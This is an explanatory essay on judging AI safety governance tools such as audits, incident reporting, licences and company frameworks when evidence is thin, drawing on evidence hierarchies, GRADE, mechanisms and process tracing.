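# How AI safety policy should weigh sparse, low-quality evidence on what works

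## Choosing AI safety rules when few have been tested

AI safety policy consists of the laws, official guidance and company practices meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Most of it now concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Fraud and faked images are already common, but the worst forms of other harms, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems, have not happened. Governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build these models, though they know very little about which rules work.

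A *governance tool*, in what follows, is any rule or practice meant to reduce harm from AI. Four kinds dominate the debate:

- An audit is an outside check on a company's models or on the way it manages them. Six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
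- Incident reporting obliges a company to tell an authority when something goes wrong. California's law SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.
- A licence makes official approval a condition of release. The MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, would set up such a regime for advanced models.
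- A company safety framework is a developer's own document on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, committed the company to halt development of a model that reached its "critical" level until specified safeguards were in place.

Legislators can combine these tools in many ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to test the models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest, based on the powers in its text. The text of a bill cannot show whether government evaluators would prevent more harm than private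 ones.

### The size of a risk and the effect of a measure

Arguments about AI rules often confuse how large a risk is with whether a given measure reduces it. Suppose a laboratory study shows that a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. That is evidence about the size of the risk, but it doesn't show whether mandatory audits would help. The auditors might miss the problem, the company might ignore them, or the novice might use another model. Some people conclude that licences are needed just because they think the danger is enormous, while others conclude that the danger is exaggerated because nobody has shown that licences work.

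The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that over 100 experts wrote or advised on, separately lists gaps in the evidence on how severe and widespread the emerging risks are, on how far mitigations can reduce them in real-world conditions, and on how to get companies to adopt those mitigations (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The size of a risk affects how much a government should be willing to spend on an uncertain remedy, but it isn't evidence that the remedy works. The main subject here is whether measures reduce harm.

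### What researchers know about effectiveness

Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited", and they attribute much of this to missing incident reporting and monitoring. Without these, outsiders cannot tell how well current practices reduce risk, or even how consistently companies follow them. The report lists 37 practices in four tables, from red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weak points) to whistleblower protection. The entries explain what each practice is and how people use it, but none estimates how much harm the practice prevents.

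Company safety frameworks have had somewhat more scrutiny. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but there are few outside assessments of whether developers keep to them, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there is no standard external audit. Bengio and colleagues cite one study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. That study is evidence about compliance rather than harm, since a company could follow its framework fully and still be guarding against the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues judge it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements in the EU, South Korea and California affect company practice or outcomes.

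Five months later, a second body reached much the same view. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, counted over 40 types of governance instrument in its preliminary report. The panel found that they were fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level, and that their real-world effectiveness was rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, and others track only inputs, such as how many staff have taken a safety course, rather than outcomes, such as how many accidents occur. The panel calls the evidence of effectiveness "thin" and warns that governance without measurement may become symbolic. It plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them, but the brief it issued in November 2026 covered the capabilities that countries need to benefit from AI (UNIN, *Thematic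 Brief on AI Capacity-Building*).

The agreement between the two reports deserves slightly less weight than it first seems to, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the earlier report in its own passage on governance instruments. Both groups found too little evidence to judge whether audits or reporting duties work, which is different from finding that they fail.

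### What a test of an audit law would look like

Suppose a country requires every AI developer to pay for an annual outside safety audit. (New York City has had an audit law for hiring software since 2023.) Developers had 20 serious incidents in the year before the law and 15 in the year after. That drop alone does not show that the law prevented five incidents.

To judge the law, though, researchers need to know the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without it. If companies were already installing better filters and incidents would have dropped to 15 anyway, the law had no effect. If AI use was growing so fast that incidents would have climbed to 30, the law prevented 15 of them. If the audits pulled engineers away from repairs that would have brought the number down to 10, the law caused five incidents. A drop from 20 incidents to 15 is consistent with all three cases.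 Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, and the main types of study do this in different ways.

In a *randomised trial*, the government would draw lots to decide which 100 of 200 developers have audits now and which 100 wait two years. Since chance decided who went first, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The waiting group then stands in for the counterfactual, and any difference in incidents too big to be luck is the effect of the audits.

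An *observational study* compares groups that were not assigned by lottery. Researchers might compare developers that chose to have audits with developers that did not. But careful companies may be both more likely to volunteer and less likely to have incidents, which would make audits look more effective than they are. A better study might use a legal cut-off. If the law requires audits only for firms above a certain revenue, researchers could compare firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, which are probably similar in other ways.

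A *case study* examines one law or one company closely, using documents, interviews and the order of events. It can show that an auditor found a flaw in March and that engineers fixed it in April, but it is harder to show that, without the audit, the engineers would not have found the flaw themselves in May.

In a *systematic review*, researchers search for all the studies on a question by rules they fixed in advance, judge the quality of each one and summarise the results, sometimes pooling the numbers. A review adds no new observations, so it depends on existing studies, and there are few studies of AI audit duties to pool so far.

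*Internal validity* is how far a study supports a causal claim about the cases it studied. *External validity* is how far the result holds in other places, times or industries. A study can have high internal validity but low external validity. The lottery among 200 developers might show beyond reasonable doubt that audits cut incidents at those firms, most of them small, yet leave a regulator unsure whether audits would do the same at a giant company with its own legal department and a model that a billion people use.

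### Why there is so little evidence

Few AI safety rules have been tested partly because few are binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews provisions in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no developer of the most capable models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Because that duty is recent and is the only one in the sample, there is little evidence there of what such duties achieve.

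The worst harms are also rare or slow to appear, which makes it hard to tell whether a rule prevents them, even when it works very well. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and that a licensing rule halves the chance to 0.5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent without the rule ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$) and about 95 percent with it ($0.995^{10} \approx 0.951$). An observer would therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the rule had worked. Smaller harms are more common, but counts of them are hard to interpret. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise could be due to more harm, wider use of AI or more diligent reporting.

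Rapid progress in AI can also make evidence out of date. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Some existing rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also raise performance by using more computing power when a model answers, which a training threshold does not count. A careful study might therefore show that the threshold caught the right models in 2024 but be no guide to whether it does in 2026. This failure of external validity across time threatens nearly every finding in the field.

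AI developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. They also have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can use. Someone studying an audit requirement would therefore depend on the audited firms for the number of incidents. The requirement could also raise that number, because auditors notice incidents that would otherwise have gone unseen, so an increase might be a sign that the rule was working.

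Finally, there is no good comparison group. The lottery among 200 developers was hypothetical. In reality, only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they sell them in many countries at once. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why comparing regions could also fail. Christoph, writing in 2026, argues that a developer can give European customers the full documentation that EU rules demand, give everyone else less, and ship the same model to both, with a possible exception for frontier models. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it because making a separate model for each market costs too much.

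A researcher might test the EU's rules by comparing harm in Europe with harm elsewhere. The rules left the model unchanged if Christoph is right, and made it safer for everybody if Iradukunda is right. In both cases the model is as safe in Europe as it is elsewhere, so the comparison may well show no difference and cannot distinguish a rule that did nothing from one that protected the whole world.

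### Deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

Risk here mostly has its ordinary meaning of a possible harm. In decision theory, the study of how to choose well, a decision is under *risk* only if the chooser knows the probabilities, as a gambler does with a fair die and a motor insurer roughly does after millions of claims. *Deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes.

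AI policy has trouble with all three. On probabilities, Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and the UN panel says the extent of the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic remains poorly understood. The dispute over the EU's code is about the causal model, since the two sides disagree about what the rules act on. How much risk is acceptable depends on values, and Bengio and colleagues expect the answer to vary between regions. Some AI harms, such as scams and faked intimate images, are closer to the insurer's situation because there are many documented cases, though systematic data on their prevalence is still limited.

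Governments choosing AI safety rules with little evidence face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. If they act early on weak evidence, they may entrench a measure that is useless or even harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed, and the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The UN panel describes the same dilemma. At the launch of its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. That was his own advice, since the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

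Adopting an untested rule can do harm. A licensing requirement can delay useful products, and a superficial audit can reassure people who ought to be worried. Once an agency and auditing firms depend on a rule, they have reasons to defend it whether or not it works.

A government that waits for proof before regulating AI has still chosen a policy. Researchers disagree over whether the demand for "evidence-based AI policy" rests on an unstated assumption that waiting is neutral. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House and six companies signed an accord in September 2026 on independent audits and internal controls, which keeps the United States with self-regulation. Such voluntary commitments are also governance tools, and Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that the safety measures companies have adopted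 voluntarily work over the long term. Someone who rejects a licensing law as unproven and relies on company promises instead is choosing one lightly tested measure over another.

Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so if a legislature waited two years for better evidence before passing it, most of the rules would not apply for about three and a half years. The wait might also produce little evidence. If companies have no duty to report incidents and nobody outside can monitor them, AI systems could become far more capable in those two years while policymakers learn hardly anything more about how to govern them.

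## Rankings of evidence and what they leave out

Medicine had to choose between poorly tested measures long before AI policy did, and one response was the *evidence hierarchy*, which ranks types of study by how much trust they deserve. Most hierarchies put randomised trials, or systematic reviews of them, at the top, observational studies below and expert opinion at the bottom. Nearly all the evidence on AI rules today would rank near the bottom. Whether that should stop a legislature from acting depends on what the ranking measures.

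### From medical trials to crime prevention

In 1979 a Canadian task force graded the evidence for medical tests to decide which ones doctors should offer healthy people at routine check-ups. Properly randomised trials ranked first, followed by non-randomised comparisons between groups, then comparisons between times or places, and finally the opinions of respected authorities. In the early 1990s Gordon Guyatt and others at McMaster University in Ontario named the wider movement evidence-based medicine.

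The idea then spread to social policy. Trials are now seen as the "gold standard" there, which the methodologist Hammersley attributes largely to the influence of evidence-based medicine. In a 1997 review for the US Congress, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland scored more than 500 evaluations of crime prevention on what became the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale. The examples below apply the scale to an imaginary audit law for AI developers.

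| Level | What researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups with and without the measure, at one time | Audited developers have fewer incidents this year than the rest |
| 2 | One group before and after | Incidents drop from 20 to 15 after the law |
| 3 | Before and after, in a group with the measure and a similar group without it | Incidents drop further than in a similar country with no such law |
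| 4 | Before and after in many groups, with adjustment for other differences | The same comparison across 30 countries, allowing for the size of each AI industry |
| 5 | Groups formed by lottery | Chance decides which developers have audits first |

Sherman's team listed a programme as working only if at least two studies at level 3 or higher had found a significant benefit and most of the other evidence agreed. The British government took a similar approach in 2013 when it launched the What Works Network, whose centres review research for people working in fields such as policing and education. The centre for local economic growth uses an adapted Maryland scale and leaves out studies below level 3. A review of AI audit laws with the same cut-off would have almost nothing to include.

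### How GRADE rates evidence

The weakness of a simple ranking is that it places a sloppy trial above an excellent observational study. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group began developing in 2000, addresses this by letting raters move evidence up or down from its starting point. More than 110 guideline organisations endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*.

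Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, describe the procedure. A panel first specifies the people it is concerned with, the measure, the alternative to the measure and the outcomes that matter. It then rates the whole body of evidence separately for each outcome, because the same studies can be reliable on deaths and unreliable on quality of life. The rating expresses the *certainty of evidence*, meaning how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the truth. There are four levels:

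- **High:** raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then look for five problems, most of which can cost one or two levels:

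- Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies. Many participants may have dropped out, for example, or the people judging the results may have known who had the treatment.
- Inconsistency means that results differ widely between studies and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness means that the people, measure or outcome in the studies differ from those the panel cares about. One panel took good trials of antiviral drugs against seasonal flu down from high to low as evidence on avian flu, because the avian virus might respond far less to the drugs.
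- Imprecision means that there were too few participants or events to pin the effect down.
- Publication bias arises when unwelcome results stay in the drawer. US regulators looked at 74 antidepressant trials and considered 38 of them positive and 36 negative. Journals carried 37 of the positive trials but only 14 of the negative ones.

Evidence can also move up the ranking for three reasons: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or the likely distortions all work against the measure, so that its true effect is probably larger than it looks. For example, if a drug seems to help even though doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients, it probably helps more than it appears to.

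Schünemann and colleagues stress that rating evidence under GRADE is not arithmetic, although the levels make it look that way. Two careful raters can disagree about whether several minor doubts together justify lowering the rating by a level. GRADE requires both to write down their reasons, so that others can see where they differ.

Two of the handbook's rules matter a lot for AI policy. Evidence from a series of cases with no comparison group usually drops from low to very low quality. Expert opinion gets no rating because it is an interpretation of evidence, so a panel should find out what evidence the experts are relying on.

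### Strong advice on weak evidence

After rating the evidence, the panel decides separately what to recommend, weighing the benefits against the harms and considering costs and how much people's values differ. A *strong* recommendation means that almost all well-informed people would choose the option. A *conditional* (or weak) one means that most would but a minority would not. Good evidence can still lead to a weak recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for an advanced lung cancer. High-certainty evidence shows that this extends life by a few months but causes serious side effects, so a panel might reasonably make only a weak recommendation.

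Poor evidence should usually rule out strong advice. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, illustrate this with hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies had suggested that it substantially reduced heart disease in women after the menopause, and in the 1990s panels issued advice that many doctors took as strong. Randomised trials later refuted the heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause, while an increase in breast cancer that had been equally uncertain turned out to be real. Weak advice would have left more of the decision to each woman.

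Andrews and colleagues allow exceptions in five situations, in which a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong:

1. Weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps in a life-threatening situation. An example is giving vitamin K to a patient on blood thinners who is bleeding into the brain.
2. The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is certain, as with head-to-toe scans that look for cancer in healthy people. The strong recommendation here is against the measure.
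3. Two options seem about equally good on weak evidence, and one is certainly less harmful. For an early stomach lymphoma, drugs that clear a bacterial infection are preferable to removing the stomach.
4. Two options are certainly equally good, and weak evidence suggests that one does more harm. Panels therefore steer pregnant women away from some blood-pressure drugs.
5. A measure has modest, well-proven benefits, and weak evidence suggests that it could be catastrophic. A panel of hormone specialists advised strongly against testosterone for men with prostate cancer.

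In practice, panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence outside these exceptions. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of their 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55 percent) rested on low-certainty (95) or very-low-certainty (65) evidence. Alexander, Brito and colleagues examined those 160 in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*. Only 25 fitted one of the five situations. In 33 the panel had underrated its evidence, 29 were statements of good practice, and 73 should have been conditional.

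WHO may be an unusually bad case. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examines eight national guidelines, in which 64 percent of the strong recommendations lacked evidence of at least moderate certainty and 18 had no studies behind them. But most of these fitted one of the five situations, usually the life-threatening one, though none of the guidelines explained this. The same paper notes that countries adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its weak ones. That gives a panel that believes in its advice a reason to overstate it, and AI advisers who want a legislature to listen have the same reason. In a simplified version of GRADE, Guyatt and colleagues (2025) keep the original rule that low certainty means a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

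### What a trial establishes

The argument for ranking trials first goes roughly like this. In an ideal trial, only the treatment can explain a difference in outcomes. Real trials come close to the ideal, so their results are the best guide to what will happen if somebody adopts the treatment. Critics mostly accept the claim about ideal trials and dispute the rest.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes methods that *clinch* a conclusion from methods that only *vouch* for it. With a clincher, the conclusion must be true if the assumptions hold. *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (Cartwright 2007) counts an ideal trial as a clincher. All other causes of the outcome are spread equally over the two groups, so if the treated group does better, the treatment must have helped at least some of its members. Other methods can clinch too, including some statistical models in economics and derivation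 from an established theory. But a deductive argument is only as secure as its premises taken together. If nine premises are almost certain and the tenth has a 50 percent chance of being true, the argument gives about 50 percent assurance of its conclusion.

Vouching evidence makes a conclusion more believable without guaranteeing it. Cartwright's example is a dispute over why poor people have worse health. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot held that low status causes stress, which damages health. The economist Angus Deaton held that illness costs people their jobs and so their income. If Deaton was right, the link between income and death should be weaker among retired people, whose income no longer depends on being fit for work, and among women, who at that time had weaker ties to paid work. Deaton found both patterns in a large American data set. The patterns don't prove his theory, but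 they are hard to explain on Marmot's. Cartwright (2011) points out that physicists justify their claims mainly with large and varied collections of evidence like this. There is no checklist for such evidence, which may be why medical guidelines favour clinchers.

Scholars disagree about whether real randomised trials come close to the ideal. The philosopher John Worrall argued in the 2000s that random assignment does not ensure that two groups are alike. Indefinitely many things might affect the outcome, so the groups are almost bound to differ in some of them. These differences would even out over endless repetitions, but researchers run the trial only once. The statistician Stephen Senn replied in 2013 that a valid analysis does not need perfect balance. It needs to account only for the combined effect of all the differences on the outcome, and the margin of error already does this.

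Senn's reply seems right for a trial with thousands of patients, but it helps little in AI policy. Suppose there are six leading developers and a lottery picks three for audits. There are 20 ways to choose the three, so even if each audited company had fewer incidents than every unaudited one, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. A flawless trial with a perfect result would only just reach the usual threshold for significance, and only if the test ignored the possibility that audits do harm.

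Deaton and Cartwright took the criticism further in 2018. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarises three of their points. Randomisation balances the groups only on average over many trials. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. A trial measures an average effect, which may be of little practical use if the effect varies a lot between people.

A trial's average result depends on the mix of companies in it. Suppose audits prevent two incidents a year at each small developer, but cause two at each large one by taking engineers away from repairs. In a trial with 80 small developers and 20 large ones, audits would prevent an average of 1.2 incidents per company a year ($0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2$). If the proportions were reversed, the same audits would cause an average of 1.2. A regulator who relied on the trial in that second setting would do harm, even though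 the result was correct for the companies studied.

Applying a trial's result in a new place requires judging whether the mix of cases is similar and whether the measure's *support factors*, the conditions it needs to work, are present. The trial doesn't provide that knowledge. Cartwright notes that it comes from the kind of fallible judgement that strict advocates of trials reject in observational studies. She sees no reason to prefer a method that is rigorous at the start and shaky afterwards to one that is fairly well reasoned throughout.

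This is a good objection to basing policy directly on a trial's results, but a weaker one to GRADE, in which raters can lower the rating by two levels for indirectness. Lowering the rating reduces confidence in the estimate, but it doesn't help a regulator work out what would happen in the new place. That usually requires knowing how the measure works.

### Mechanisms as a second kind of evidence

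A *mechanism* is the process by which a measure changes what people or organisations do. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. A correlation may be due to some third factor, and knowing the mechanism helps to rule that out. Something else may cancel the effect of a real mechanism, and only a correlation can show that a net effect remains. Williamson and others have since developed this view under the name *evidential pluralism* and extended it to the social sciences.

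A well-designed trial that also tracks the intermediate steps can provide both kinds of evidence, so evidential pluralism doesn't require two separate studies. Pluralists object to treating evidence of mechanism as a poor substitute for a trial, because it helps answer a different question. Cartwright makes the related argument in *What evidence should guidelines take note of?* that guidelines need more kinds of causal evidence than trials supply. Realist reviewers go further and build whole reviews around mechanisms.

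The standard historical example can support either side. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among mothers fell from about 18 percent in April to about 2 percent in June. Many doctors rejected his explanation, partly because they had no germ theory to make sense of it. Pluralists say this shows that scientists require a mechanism before they accept a cause. One can also conclude that they shouldn't have required one here, because women died while doctors waited for it. Even if Russo and Williamson are right about what it takes to *establish* a cause, it may be worth acting before anybody has established it.

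### When a good explanation is wrong

The best defence of hierarchies is that highly ranked evidence has shown convincing theories to be wrong. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, so in the 1980s it seemed obvious that they would save lives, and doctors prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then assigned 755 patients to the drugs and 743 to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, as expected, but more than doubled the death rate.

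Social policy has similar cases, such as the "Scared Straight" programmes, which took teenagers into prisons so that inmates could frighten them away from crime. In 2013, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues pooled seven randomised trials and found that the odds of offending were about 68 percent higher among the teenagers who had gone than among those who had not.

Reversals like these are common. CrossFit's *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* reports 396 among more than 3,000 trials in three leading journals. Researchers choose what to test and editors favour surprises, so this rate of about one in eight can't be applied to medical practice as a whole. But the reversals do show that an intelligent explanation with wide professional support is often wrong.

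A pluralist can accept all of this. The heart drugs had a mechanism but no evidence that patients who took them lived longer, so on the Russo-Williamson view nobody should have considered the benefit established. The cases count against relying on a mechanism alone, which is a strong temptation in AI policy because mechanisms are easy to find. For example, audits may find faults before the public does, or they may only give false reassurance. Without outcome data, people tend to pick whichever account supports the policy they already wanted.

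### The parachute argument

Critics of evidence hierarchies often say that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The joke comes from *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003), a mock systematic review in which Smith and Pell searched medical databases for such trials and found none. They note that the evidence for parachutes is only observational, and that some people have survived falls without one while others have died using one. They suggest that either people accept that common sense may apply in exceptional circumstances, or the strictest believers in trials should volunteer for a placebo-controlled trial of parachutes.

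The parachute joke is a fair objection to a rule that only trials count, but not to GRADE. Under GRADE, observational evidence starts with a low rating, but raters can move it up two levels for a very large effect. Parachutes raise survival from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent, as Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018) note in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, so a panel could rate the evidence for them as high without any trial. Pluralists would also accept that parachutes work, since the physics of air resistance is not in doubt.

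Hayes and colleagues then checked how well people use the analogy. They found 35 medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes in articles citing Smith and Pell. Researchers had tested 22 of these in randomised trials, and only six had shown a statistically significant benefit. Where Hayes and colleagues could calculate the size of the benefit, doctors had to treat between three and nine patients for one to gain. Those are excellent treatments, but they are far less effective than parachutes. The lack of a significant result doesn't prove that the others are useless, but experts are evidently not very reliable when they say that something is too obvious to test.

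Yeh and colleagues (2018) eventually ran the trial, published as *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They approached 92 aircraft passengers, of whom 23 agreed to take part, and randomly gave each participant a parachute or an empty backpack. The participants jumped an average of 0.6 metres from parked aircraft. Nobody in either group died or had a major injury, so the trial found no difference between parachutes and empty backpacks. The passengers who did not take part were flying at an average of 9,146 metres and 800 kilometres an hour.

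The trial was really randomised, and its result was true of the people in it. A rater who used GRADE properly would mark it down severely for indirectness, and also for imprecision, because it had 23 participants and no injuries. But the rater would have to notice the altitude and understand why it matters, which is easy with aeroplanes. The equivalent flaw in a trial of AI audits would be much harder to spot, because nobody knows yet which features of a developer decide whether an audit helps.

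Yeh and colleagues also warn that when people already believe a measure works, those willing to go without it in a trial may be the ones with least to gain from it. If a government asked for volunteers for an audit lottery, the companies most likely to sign up might be those that expected auditors to find nothing.

### Grading a claim about incident reporting

Suppose a legislator asks a panel to grade the claim that incident reporting reduces harm from AI. The panel first has to make the claim precise. It might ask whether AI incidents would seriously injure fewer people each year if developers of the most capable models had to report incidents, as under California's SB 53, than if disclosure were voluntary.

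The panel has nothing to rate on that exact question, since no government has run a trial and California's law is still new. It could widen its search to other industries, where it might find a decent study in which accidents fell after airlines had to report near misses. The evidence would start at a rating of low because the study is observational. It would drop to very low for risk of bias if there was no comparison group and aircraft were getting safer anyway. The panel would also mark it down for indirectness, because airlines are not AI developers, but very low is already the bottom of the scale. Nothing in the example justifies raising the rating again. If fifty experts supported the duty, the panel would have to ask what evidence they had seen, and it would probably be the same airline study.

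A rating of very low means that the legislator has no reliable estimate of how many injuries the duty would prevent, and that the first good study could completely change the existing estimates. A useless measure can have the same rating as an excellent one that nobody has studied.

The rating also can't help much with choosing between tools. Licences, audits and company safety frameworks would probably be rated very low too, and so would the claim that existing law is enough. GRADE was built for a field in which some options have been tested in trials and others haven't, and it can't separate options that all get the lowest rating.

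Evidence about how an incident-reporting duty works can still help in judging it. For a report to prevent harm by spreading lessons, the developer has to notice the incident and report it, officials have to understand it and warn other developers, and those developers have to fix the same fault. If each of these five steps had an independent 80 percent chance of happening, the chain would work about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). These numbers are invented, but researchers could check the steps long before they could measure any change in injuries. If officials never warned anyone, that would count heavily against a duty meant to work this way. The duty might still help by making developers more careful, because they dislike having to report.

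Under GRADE's ordinary rule, the panel could recommend the duty only conditionally, and a stronger recommendation would need one of the five exceptions. The exception for life-threatening situations is an imperfect fit, because Andrews and colleagues had in mind patients who were already in mortal danger, whereas experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The answer also depends on what the panel treats as the intervention. It could evaluate the release of a powerful new model instead of a law. If the model has modest, well-proven benefits and weak evidence suggests that it could be catastrophic, the case resembles testosterone for men with prostate cancer, and GRADE's guidance would permit a strong recommendation against release. The evidence about the danger is the same as when the panel evaluates a law, but now the developer has to justify going ahead, rather than the regulator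 having to justify interfering. GRADE has no rule for choosing between these two framings, and the choice depends largely on which mistake would be worse.

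## What a single case can show

Most research on AI rules so far consists of case studies, which usually get GRADE's lowest rating because they have no comparison group. But researchers can estimate the counterfactual without one, by searching a single case for evidence that would probably exist if a measure had caused the outcome and probably wouldn't otherwise. Suppose a developer begins testing its models for help with cyberattacks a month after an audit law passes. The timing could be a coincidence, but an email in which the head of engineering orders the tests because "the auditors will ask" would be much harder to explain if the law had made no difference.

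Political scientists call this method *process tracing*. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to tell rival explanations apart, and recognising it takes background knowledge. The political scientist James Mahoney describes the method as combining existing generalisations with observations from a single case. The email, for example, is diagnostic only because managers don't usually credit auditors with work they had planned anyway.

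### Four tests of a causal claim

Collier sorts evidence by whether a hypothesis must pass a test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The answers give four kinds of test, which he illustrates with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

- A *straw in the wind* makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. Straker had a bill in his pocket for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about. This hints at an affair, debts and a motive for fixing the race, but proves none of them.
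- A hypothesis must pass a *hoop test* to stay in contention. Somebody drugged the stable boy by hiding opium in his curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night. That eliminates Fitzroy Simpson, an outsider whom the police suspect.
- A *smoking gun* strongly supports a hypothesis if it turns up, but its absence does little damage. The curry is a smoking gun for the idea that the plot began in Straker's own household.
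- A *doubly decisive* test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest. A single piece of evidence rarely does this, but a combination can. Hoop tests rule out Simpson and suicide, and several weaker clues then point to the horse, which kicked Straker when he tried to injure it.

The curry appears twice because the type of test depends on the hypothesis. It also depends on what the investigator already knows. For example, Collier counts the surgical knife Straker was carrying as a smoking gun if such knives are extraordinarily unusual, but as a straw in the wind if they are only a bit odd. Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, and later researchers replaced the yes-or-no questions with questions of degree.

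### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* measures those degrees. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the table, the hypothesis is that an audit law changed a company's behaviour, and its starting probability is 30 percent. All the numbers are invented.

| Test and example | Chance of finding it if the law changed behaviour | Chance of finding it if not | Probability after finding it | Probability after looking and not finding it |
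|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: the company hired more safety staff | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop: managers knew of the law before they changed anything | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun: an email orders tests because of the auditors | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive: full minutes give the law as the reason | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

Finding the email greatly raises the probability that the law influenced the company, because the likelihood ratio is 20 (20 percent divided by 1 percent). Not finding it lowers that probability only slightly, because most companies that responded to the law would not have written such an email. Failing the hoop test is more informative than passing it. Plenty of managers know about laws that they ignore, so passing is weak evidence of influence, but failing is strong evidence against it because a law is very unlikely to influence managers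 who have never heard of it.

The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule says that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

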